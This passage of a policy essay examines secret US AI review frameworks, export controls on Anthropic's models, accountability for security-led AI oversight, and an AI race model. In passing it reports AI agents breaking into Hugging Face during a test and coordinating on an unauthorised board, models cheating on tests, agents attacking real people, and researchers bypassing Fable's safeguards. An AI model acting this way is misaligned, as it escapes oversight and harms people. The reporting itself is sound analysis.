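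The first batch of records arrived within two weeks. Officials had redacted nearly all the text in its 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus reproduced some of the blank pages and found almost nothing legible except the names of two White House officials (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It withheld all 30 records, 60 pages in total. Its letter of 30 October came with an index of the records, and Protect Democracy posted the letter and index on its website. The most detailed account of the two documents is a blog post, Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

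| Records | Pages | Dates | FOIA exemptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Each number refers to a ground on which the law allows an agency to refuse.

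- Exemption 1 protects information that the government has classified for reasons of national security. The letter claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".
- Exemption 3 protects information that another law keeps secret. The government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies that share information about cyber threats.
- Exemption 4 protects confidential business information. The government argued that it had drawn the trusted partners from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence.
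- Exemption 5 protects internal deliberations, legal advice and communications with the president.

Courts interpret these exemptions narrowly and require the agency to prove that they apply, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in an unrelated case. The agency must also release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the secret part.

By that standard, the government has a respectable case for withholding customer lists and a draft that contains legal advice. Withholding the framework is harder to defend. In August an official reportedly described it as unclassified, but in October the government invoked the exemption for classified information. Somebody may have classified it in between, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. The protection for deliberations also fits a draft better than a finished document that the White House had already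 discussed with companies. The government claims that it can't safely release any part of the seven pages. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of early November.

Readers can learn a little from the index alone. On 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, officials began telling companies which partners they had cleared. The government was therefore deciding who could use a new model before it had finished writing the rules for doing so.

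### What outsiders lose

Independent testers need to know what the government tests for, so that they can check its methods and avoid duplicating its work. Protect Democracy gives the example of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Researchers are working on ways to prevent a repeat, but they can't find out whether the federal review looks for this kind of failure or whether their remedies will conflict with its requirements.

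Americans for Responsible Innovation makes a similar point with a comparison to banking, where outside auditors have to understand how regulators define a violation. If no outsider can examine a test, the public cannot tell whether it is excellent or misses an obvious way of getting past a model's safeguards.

Buyers lose a source of advice independent of the seller. A hospital choosing between two American models can read the developers' published reports, but the developers decide what to include. The hospital also can't learn whether a supplier is one of the trusted partners with early access to a better model.

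Legislators are in a similar position. Members of Congress may get private briefings, but state legislators have less claim to them. Protect Democracy told the court that California's legislature faced votes on AI standards at the end of its session without having seen the federal framework. If the state and federal rules conflict, nobody outside the process will find out until a company has to obey both.

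Developers may lose the most in safety, because secrecy keeps them from learning from one another's failures. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on why its safeguards had failed. METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups it had invited to investigate, published their own analysis on the same day, 26 August. They found in about 1,300 transcripts that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board, and that some 700 of them took part in the attack. Any other company could read these reports and check whether its own test environments had the same weakness.

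All of that became public within about six weeks of the incident, because OpenAI chose to allow it. If government testers had found the same weakness during a confidential review, they could have warned other developers in private. But the public doesn't know whether they would, and a small company outside the process might never hear about the weakness.

In September, 28 organisations asked Trump in a letter to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They ranged from the libertarian-leaning conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, and warned that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. Stan (2026) makes the same complaint in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noting that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the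 preview.

The disadvantage is probably smaller for open-source developers than these critics imply, because the framework reportedly doesn't apply to their models. A small company with a closed model has more reason to complain, because it may need months to prepare for a review and can't prepare for requirements it hasn't seen.

Allies also have to guess whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), nobody outside can establish this. The answer mattered in practice to the British institute when the White House asked companies to hold back models from the institute's testers.

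### The case for secrecy

Some of what a testing body knows is dangerous to publish. A good set of test questions about nerve agents focuses on the steps where an amateur would fail, so it also shows the amateur what to learn. A description of how to get past a model's safeguards helps attackers until the developer fixes the weakness.

Publishing a test can also ruin it without helping any attacker. A developer who has the questions can train a model to answer them safely while leaving the underlying ability intact. Models can also spoil a test by looking up published answers online, as CAISI caught some of them doing. A test that stays secret remains useful for longer, whether it serves a body concerned with public safety or one concerned with national security.

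Secrecy may also help governments get access. Companies let testers see their unreleased models and the weak points in their safeguards because they trust the testers to be discreet. Developers might show much less to a government that promised to publish everything.

Even a result published without details can be sensitive. If a government announces that one unreleased model is far better at hacking than any other, it tells foreign intelligence services which company to steal from. Budd asked for more publication and acknowledged the danger of theft in the same letter.

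A court declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026) cites an article in which Jake Taylor, a former White House science official, argues that the government should create public, standardised tools for testing AI. He thinks the value of trustworthy standards outweighs the risk that adversaries will learn from them. His argument is persuasive for the general design of a test, but much less so for the questions in a biological weapons test, where a single leak could do lasting harm.

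### Separating the dangerous details

AI testers can publish what their tests cover and keep the questions secret, much as school exam boards publish the syllabus but withhold the questions until the day of the exam.

| Material | Harm that publication could do | What a government could still publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about weapons | Show an attacker which steps are difficult | The subjects covered and how experts mark the answers |
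| Working exploits | Let attackers copy them | The type of flaw at once, and more detail after the repair |
| Ordinary test items | Let developers train on them | A few examples, and whole tests once they are out of use |
| Criteria for review | Very little | The full text |
| Numerical thresholds | Let a developer aim just below the line | The ability measured and the reasons for the level chosen |
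| Summary results | Draw thieves to an unreleased model | A rating for each type of risk, once the model is on sale |
| Names of trusted partners | Show attackers who holds a powerful hacking tool | The selection criteria and the number of partners |

Thresholds are the hardest of these to categorize. A developer who knows the exact score that triggers a review might adjust a model to fall just short of it. But the developers in the American process are the people most able to do this, and the order allows the government to share assessments with them. Hiding the score from everyone else does little to prevent gaming, although it may keep foreign governments from learning exactly what worries the United States.

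The critics aren't asking for the dangerous details. Protect Democracy left the benchmarks and the threshold out of its request. The 28 organisations accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold parts of the framework, and asked for its standards, requirements, structure and "operational details". The operational details could be sensitive, depending on what officials wrote. The rest is close to what Britain or any other government would publish about a product inspection.

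Testers and companies have already divided material in this way. OpenAI described the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent only after fixing them, and the NNSA put its list of warning signs into a form Anthropic could use. Both cases took extra work because somebody had to decide sentence by sentence what was safe to release, and a small office with a flat budget may find it cheaper to publish nothing.

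### What the British institute has published

The AI Security Institute is a good test of whether security framing has to lead to secrecy, because it has "security" in its name and partners in defence and intelligence. Since the renaming, it has published its research agenda, a report on trends in frontier AI, and a series of results about named models, including Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. Its sabotage study reported results for each model separately and described the weaknesses of the tests.

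It also published its report on the agents that attacked real people and organisations during its hacking tests, and included its own share of the blame. The report dealt with hacking and an embarrassing mistake by a security body, so an official who wanted to classify it could easily have found a reason.

These publications weaken the argument that testers must stay quiet to keep access. Several are unflattering to Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies kept giving the institute access to their models. They may have put up with the publicity because the institute's tests are useful to them, or because refusing a government would look worse. A less respected tester might not get the same treatment.

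But the British institute also keeps some of its methods secret, and much of the public detail about its biological testing came from OpenAI. It has been most open about sabotage, cheating and deception, where a reader learns how a model behaves but not how to build a weapon. That division seems roughly right. Outsiders still can't tell how many unwelcome results the institute has withheld, because it doesn't publish a list of everything it tests.

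CAISI's history also supports this, since it kept publishing for a year after receiving its national security mandate in June 2025. It released an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that September, the study of cheating in December and another evaluation of a DeepSeek model in May 2026. Publication halted only in June 2026, in the same weeks as the classified benchmarking and the NSA's new powers.

More dangerous models can't fully explain the secrecy, because Britain also tested Mythos and published within a week. A more important difference is probably that the American government gave security agencies authority over part of the testing, while Britain left it with a civilian institute that had security partners. Transferring work to security agencies therefore seems to lead to secrecy more reliably than relabelling it as security work does. But the two countries differ in other ways too.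 The United States, for instance, has more to lose from a leak because the strongest models belong to American companies.

Reason's *Trump promised transparency. His administration keeps finding new ways to hide records* (2026), which covers government records of every kind, describes the Trump administration's repeated efforts to weaken FOIA and similar laws. An administration with these habits might have withheld an AI framework however it was labeled.

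The October index partly supports that suspicion. The government claimed at least one exemption other than national security for every record. If a judge rejected the national-security claims under Exemption 1, officials could still try to withhold all 60 pages by citing business confidentiality, internal deliberations and the cybersecurity law.

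## Who can hold security-led AI oversight to account?

So far, almost nobody outside the executive branch has held security-led AI oversight to account. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, using an export-control power that requires no public explanation and no advance approval from a court or Congress. The restrictions ended before any judge ruled on them. Authority over AI has since moved towards the White House and the director of national intelligence, while Congress has asked questions and drafted bills.

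### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that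 the company refused.

On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence, even those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

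Two weeks of talks followed. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to more than 100 American companies and agencies, and on 30 June he lifted the controls entirely. Fable was back online the next day. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), though export law defines no such standard.

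By then the government had also approached OpenAI. Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science, had asked the company to restrict GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before release. OpenAI complied on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had not expected restrictions as severe as government approval of each customer and a limit of about 20 partners.

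| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form | Order from the Commerce Department | Request from two White House offices |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Law cited | Export-control law | None |
| Threatened penalties | Civil and criminal | None |
| Access under the limits | Nobody for two weeks, then more than 100 organisations for Mythos 5 | A small group of partners |
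| End of the limits | 30 June | Approval for a broad launch reported on 8 July |

Unlike the British renaming, Lutnick's letter was an exceptional measure in the sense of securitization theory, although he took it under an existing law.

### How an export control reaches a chatbot

Export controls traditionally cover things that cross borders. When a user abroad sends Fable a question, they receive an answer, but the model stays on servers run for Anthropic. The Commerce Department still applied the Export Administration Regulations to the model, which it enforces under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

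- They cover technical information as well as physical goods.
- They treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export".
- They let the department send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and in private.

The department has often sent such letters to chipmakers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that they usually concern particular customers, and an order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

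Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* called the legal framework "facially plausible" but doubted that remote use of a model counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the case against the order in more detail. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and in 2016 the department said that potential access to a technology is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A Fable user never sees the model's parameters or source code. The department could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions, a technique called distillation. But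 the rules on deemed exports exempt a program's machine-readable version, even though a patient engineer can work backwards from it to the source code.

The letter also relied on a provision about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the ban also applied to a Canadian nurse using Fable to plan a holiday.

Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that the model's answers could themselves be controlled technology if they help someone build a cyber weapon. But Lutnick's letter named the models and did not mention particular answers.

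### When a voluntary review works as a licence

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed ten days before the letter, disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the government created one anyway.

The description is almost literally true of Anthropic, which for 18 days needed a licence to offer its product to foreigners. It applies less directly to OpenAI, since a developer may refuse a request to delay a model. But since June every developer has known that the government can force a finished product off the market within hours. A company will probably accept a short delay to avoid that if it sells to large businesses, wants federal contracts or is about to sell shares, as both Anthropic and OpenAI hoped to do.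 It then waits for officials to approve a wider release, as it would if it needed a licence.

A real licensing system would at least tell applicants what they have to prove. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew the requirements. Licence applicants can usually also get reasons for a refusal and appeal against it.

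The June order doesn't fill the gap. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order never defines the "trusted partners" who get a model early or limits how long they may have it to themselves. The essay predicts that the largest developers will like this arrangement because it lends them the government's authority and keeps competitors out.

The case of GPT-5.6 supports only part of that prediction. The government restricted the model to an approved group, but for less than two weeks, and OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The practice seems to have continued afterward, since the records the White House has withheld include messages dated as late as 17 September to companies about early-access partners.

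Discretion also lets the government do very little. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. By November, his administration had not said how it would check that they complied.

### A real danger, arbitrary licensing or retaliation?

The administration's defenders present the order as a reluctant response to a dangerous capability. Sacks said the flaw allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its product ahead of safety. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. If someone could unlock that ability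 through Fable, which anyone could use, officials had good reason to act quickly.

The public evidence so far doesn't show that anyone could. Anthropic tested the one exploit in Amazon's report on eight other models, including a Chinese one and its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce it. The company also says that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic is a party to the dispute, and neither CAISI's own assessment nor Amazon's report is public. An official who saw only a first report of a bypass might also sensibly fear a broader one would follow.

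Another official said instead that the model had to stay locked down until the government's own national security systems were stronger, which might take a few weeks, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. If that was the reason, the problem was the model's ability rather than a particular flaw, and a new classifier would not have solved it. The same reason would have justified restricting any model of similar ability, which fits the later request to OpenAI better than it fits an order aimed at one company.

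The theory that the government was punishing Anthropic starts with the Pentagon declaring the company a supply chain risk in February. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that ruled out domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge later found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. When the export order arrived, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, wrote that it proved he had been right to throw the company out "forever". At that point, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

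Other facts count against retaliation as the main motive. The complaint came from Amazon, which loses money when Anthropic does badly. Officials tried persuasion before they issued the order, and they lifted it within three weeks. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as evidence that the government wasn't singling Anthropic out. That evidence is incomplete, because Anthropic faced criminal penalties while OpenAI received a request. But OpenAI agreed to its request and Anthropic had turned one down, so the harsher treatment could reflect either hostility or the refusal.

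The charge of arbitrary licensing is the best supported, mostly because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter, and the government had published no threshold for when a model is too dangerous to sell. The classified tests that the June order called for did not exist yet. "Without statute" slightly overstates the case, since Lutnick cited a statute, but Congress had not written it for this purpose.

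Some of those worried about catastrophic risk, including Anthropic, had wanted the government to have this kind of power. A few days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models based on outside assessments, with protections against political favouritism. Anthropic repeated that view in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and asked for a process set out in law. National security arguments had given the government a way to stop a frontier model after years of safety arguments had failed to do so, but the outside assessments and protections were missing.

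### Who directs the testers now

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had an informal role in directing CAISSI, the American testing centre. The centre's officials had recently been asked to report to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

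Critics fear the arrangement will politicise judgements about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and officials could soften findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do the work. Others think being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

A direct line to the White House could give the centre more influence but also weaken its independence. During the June dispute, it had technical knowledge but little say in the outcome. It already had little formal independence, since it belongs to NIST, part of the department whose secretary signed the letter to Anthropic, and Congress has not yet written it into law. In practice, its distance from the president's staff and its habit of publishing gave it some protection. It has now stopped publishing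 its findings on American models, so outsiders would have difficulty noticing if someone softened one.

Britain also moved its institute closer to the prime minister, but it announced the reorganisation, so a member of the House of Lords could object. Legislators cannot debate an informal instruction until somebody leaks it.

Jay Clayton holds three posts above the centre. He became director of national intelligence in August and took charge of the White House's AI policy in October, a role that covers domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). In late November he also became acting national cyber director, a post he will hold until the Senate confirms Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer (Isenstadt and Curi 2026, *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*).

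The cyber director's office is one of two offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Clayton also oversees the intelligence community, including the NSA, whose director decides which models qualify for federal review. He therefore has some authority over which models qualify, the policy that follows, and one of the offices that negotiates with developers.

This makes oversight easier in one respect, because Congress now knows whom to ask. During the June dispute, several officials helped make policy, and Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described a deepening clash between the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the previous cyber director, Sean Cairncross. But fewer senior officials are now in a position to disagree with Clayton. The civilian agency that helps power companies and hospitals defend their computers might have dissented, but it has lost a third of its staff. Geller (2026),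 in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found it missing from public discussion of the group that Clayton leads.

### What the usual checks can do

A federal agency making a new rule must normally publish a draft, invite comments and respond to them, a process called notice and comment. An "is informed" letter avoids this process because it binds a single company and takes effect immediately. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that requires notice and comment. A voluntary framework avoids the process too, because on paper it requires nothing of anyone.

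Some exemption is reasonable. If a model could help someone shut down a power grid, officials could not spend months collecting comments before acting. But an emergency justifies skipping consultation only at the start. The department could have published its reasons, and the steps other developers should take, once the danger had passed. Just Security suggested public guidance of this kind in June.

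**Judicial review.** The same exemption removes the ordinary way to challenge an agency's decision in court. A company can still argue that the agency exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution. Judges tend to defer to the executive on how serious a threat is, but less on what a statute means.

Legion LegalTech, a company that had built its product on Fable, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarises its claim that the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control law. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. No judge decided whether using a model is an export, so the department can argue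 again that it is.

This is a familiar problem with short-lived orders. In an earlier case about licences to export military goods, the State Department told a company that it would stop refusing the company's applications. The D.C. Circuit (2007) then dismissed the company's appeal as moot and set aside the lower court's judgment. An agency can therefore avoid an unfavourable precedent by backing down in time.

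Invoking national security doesn't always defeat a lawsuit, however. Anthropic won a ruling against the supply chain designation even though the Pentagon had called the company a security risk. The designation had lasted long enough for a judge to rule on it, and Anthropic had decided to fight. In June the company had more to gain from negotiating, because every day in court would have been another day without its best products. It promised the government earlier access to its models, dedicated staff and a share of its computing power.

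**Inspectors general** are watchdogs inside federal departments who can demand documents and must report to Congress. The one at the Commerce Department could examine who asked for the June order and what evidence Lutnick had seen, including secret evidence that a journalist could not obtain. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies is more constrained, because the director of national intelligence can stop an inquiry to protect vital national security interests. The director must then explain the decision to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days.

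The White House has no inspector general. If its staff give CAISI instructions informally, the Commerce Department's inspector general can question the recipients but has little authority over the White House staff. Trump also dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, which may make their successors more cautious.

**Congress.** Several senators have written to the administration about the voluntary framework, and in August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its assessments. Only Congress could give the government a clear power to stop a dangerous model and set the conditions for using that power. The Center for American Progress wants the power to be temporary, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. It described two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts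 at parts of this.

A committee's letters and questions have little force unless it is willing to follow them with subpoenas or budget cuts. Secrecy weakens them further, because an agency can answer in a closed briefing that members are not allowed to repeat. Responsibility is also split among the committees that deal with export controls, intelligence, cybersecurity and science, so each sees only part of what the agencies are doing.

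Congress has more power over Clayton than over most presidential advisers, who rarely testify. The Senate confirmed him as intelligence director, and on 18 November he answered questions from a House committee about recent computer outages. Davies also needs the Senate's approval. The office she hopes to lead told OpenAI who could have its new model, and senators could use her hearing to ask on what authority it did so.

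## Does a security frame strengthen the race with China?

A security frame can strengthen the race when it presents China as the main danger, but there is little evidence that renaming the two institutes did so. American and Chinese leaders described AI as a contest years before 2025. In the autumn of 2026, when security language was at its height, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents but accepted no limits on AI development.

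Security language may feed the race because a security argument needs an adversary, and for American officials the obvious candidate is China. If they accept that, progress in Chinese laboratories worries them more than faults in American models, and a rule that slows American companies looks like a concession to Beijing. This is the race mindset, the belief that a rival's lead in AI is the main danger and that slowing down for safety is therefore a loss. Senator Ted Cruz expressed it in 2025 when he said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations" (quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Chinese officials can reason the same way about the United States, and each side then sees the other's haste as confirming its fears.

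### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of such a race between teams of AI developers, though the teams could equally be countries. The rules below are for two teams that know neither their own capabilities nor each other's.

- Each team has a capability somewhere between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
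- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the higher score, capability minus safety, wins the race. Precautions therefore slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and its rival's safe win at 1 − e.

The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A security frame would enter the model through e, since anyone who describes a Chinese lead as a threat to national survival is arguing for a high value.

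Suppose both teams have chosen the same s, and one of them considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

The cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the expected gain from the cut is ε × se/μ.

But the team already had a 50% chance of winning, and if it wins, the probability of disaster is now higher by ε. The expected loss is therefore ε/2.

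The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

se/μ = 1/2, so s = μ/(2e)

If the formula gives more than 1, both teams take full precautions. This level of safety is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing its choice alone. For n teams, Armstrong and colleagues give the general result s = μ/(en), which is the same formula when n is 2.

When μ is 1 and enmity (e) is 0.6, each team chooses a safety level of about 0.83, and the risk of disaster is about 17%. If e rises to 0.9, safety falls to about 0.56 and the risk rises to 44%. The technology is the same in both cases, and each team still wins half the time, so the extra danger gives neither an advantage. If e is 0.5 or less, both teams take full precautions and the risk disappears.

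Adding a third team raises the risk as much as the extra enmity does. With three teams and e at 0.6, the risk is again 44%. This matters for the United States, where several companies are racing one another and would keep racing if China dropped out.

What the teams know also changes the risk. The paper's formulas give these figures for two teams with μ = 1:

| What each team knows | Risk at e = 0.6 | Risk at e = 0.9 |
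| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 17% | 44% |
| Only its own capability | 58% | 65% |
| Both capabilities | 48% | 63% |

A team has a reason to gamble if it knows it is weak, and to cut corners if it knows its rival is close behind. Intelligence agencies try to find out how far rivals have got, so involving them could raise the risk even if nobody became more hostile. The jump from 17% to 44% is the largest in the table. When each team knows both teams' capabilities, the same rise in enmity adds 15 percentage points instead of 27.

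### What the model leaves out

Nobody has measured e for Washington or Beijing, or shown that a change of vocabulary affects it. The values 0.6 and 0.9 are illustrations. A high e may also be accurate: if a Chinese victory really would be nearly as bad as a disaster, American officials would have reason to race whatever language they used. Critics of the security frame therefore have to show that it exaggerates the danger of a Chinese victory.

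The model has one race with one finish, whereas real developers release one system after another and can learn from accidents. It counts only the winner's precautions, so it ignores the possibility that a team in second place releases a system that helps a terrorist make a weapon. It also assumes that safety always reduces speed. That is often true, as when Anthropic's new classifier for Fable blocked more harmless coding requests, but a safer product may also sell better.

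Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge some simplifications. Real teams may have different levels of enmity, have only a vague idea of each other's abilities, and adjust their precautions gradually.

The model's most important omission for policy is government. No regulator can set a minimum level of safety, and no treaty can bind both sides. If a regulator or treaty forced both teams to keep s at 0.9, each would still win half the time and the risk would fall to 10%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements of this kind, building trust, and merging projects. They also note that secrecy, which reduces the risk in their model, can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

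### How an arms race lowers the bar

In practice, a country expresses its choice of s through risk thresholds, the levels of danger above which somebody has to act. Khlaaf and Myers West show how precise these can be. For nuclear power, Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in daily life. Engineers use similar figures for equipment, and at the strictest of four levels on one widely used scale, a safety system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

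AI has no agreed thresholds like these. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that without them, the need to stay ahead of China becomes a reason to tolerate systems that would fail the older standards. Developers then offer general tests of a model's abilities, where a military engineer would want tests for a particular job. Aviation regulators, by comparison, certify a specific design for specific conditions rather than vehicles in general. The paper names Britain's AI Security Institute among the government bodies that take the general approach.

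According to the paper, using AI models in military systems could help China, contrary to the arms-race argument. The models' training data and suppliers introduce new weaknesses into those systems, which China could exploit.

Starr's career suggests that a country can take a rival very seriously and still insist on strict limits. He approved of the decision to use atomic bombs against Japan, and he worked out his ideas about acceptable risk during the arms race with the Soviet Union.

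The paper is weaker on cause and effect. It doesn't identify a decision in which officials cited China and then accepted a higher chance of failure. Its closest example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that was supposed to work out how to evaluate generative AI. The group ended by creating a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation", with few details about how anyone would test the systems. That looks like haste, but the Pentagon might have wanted to move quickly even without a Chinese rival.

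Khlaaf and Myers West also dismiss existential risk from AI as speculative, so they wouldn't much regret losing some of the work that the security frame is meant to protect. Mythos and the break-in at Hugging Face have since undercut their doubts about what AI models can do. Their doubts about reliability have held up better, because the agents that broke in were supposed to be taking a test.

### Mutually assured deregulation

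The legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes a similar argument about regulation in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He calls the policy of winning first and regulating later the "Regulation Sacrifice". The policy makes sense only if three things are true.

**The lead has to last.** Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. He also points to DeepSeek, which roughly matched a leading OpenAI model in January 2025 using chips that American export controls had limited. This is good evidence that leads were short at the time, but it is almost two years old. Benchmark gaps also tend to shrink as both models approach the maximum score, even if one remains well ahead on harder tasks.

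**For the race argument to hold, rules have to slow developers down enough to matter.** Abiri thinks they usually don't. In a pilot of NIST's framework for managing AI risks, 67% of participating companies said it had streamlined their internal reviews. He also points out that Chinese companies face oversight, since Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators completed a security assessment. But this example weakens his case, because six months is a long delay if a lead in AI lasts only months. Abiri responds that the delay depends on how the rules are designed, and that most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once officials had standardised the paperwork.

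**Winning the race has to add more security than rushing removes.** Abiri most firmly denies that it does. A government that drops oversight to win leaves everyone more exposed to AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, and eventually to systems that nobody controls. A rival also doesn't have to win if it can copy the winner's model. The parameters of Meta's LLaMA, for example, leaked within weeks of its announcement in 2023.

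The title refers to both countries doing this. China's final rules for generative AI in July 2023 dropped a plan to license every service in advance but kept the security assessments and political censorship. Abiri connects the change to competition, but acknowledges that the evidence about Chinese motives is circumstantial because Beijing makes such decisions in private.

His most useful evidence about the testing institutes comes from OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the US government. The company proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government on national security in exchange for relief from the 781 AI bills then before state legislatures. CAISI also offers voluntary testing for national security. OpenAI was proposing such testing as a substitute for stronger oversight, whereas a supporter of the security frame might see it as a first step towards that oversight.

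Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation and rejected it, even though supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. So lawmakers can resist the race argument, even though it is powerful.

### The case for keeping a lead

The race model also supports the other side. When each team knows both teams' capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader can choose a safety level of Δ/e and still win. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its safety to Δ below the leader's, which would make winning so dangerous that the team would do no better than if it let the leader win.

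| Size of the lead | Leader's safety at e = 0.6 | Leader's safety at e = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A bigger lead therefore increases safety, but at the higher level of enmity, the leader needs a lead 50% larger to be equally careful.

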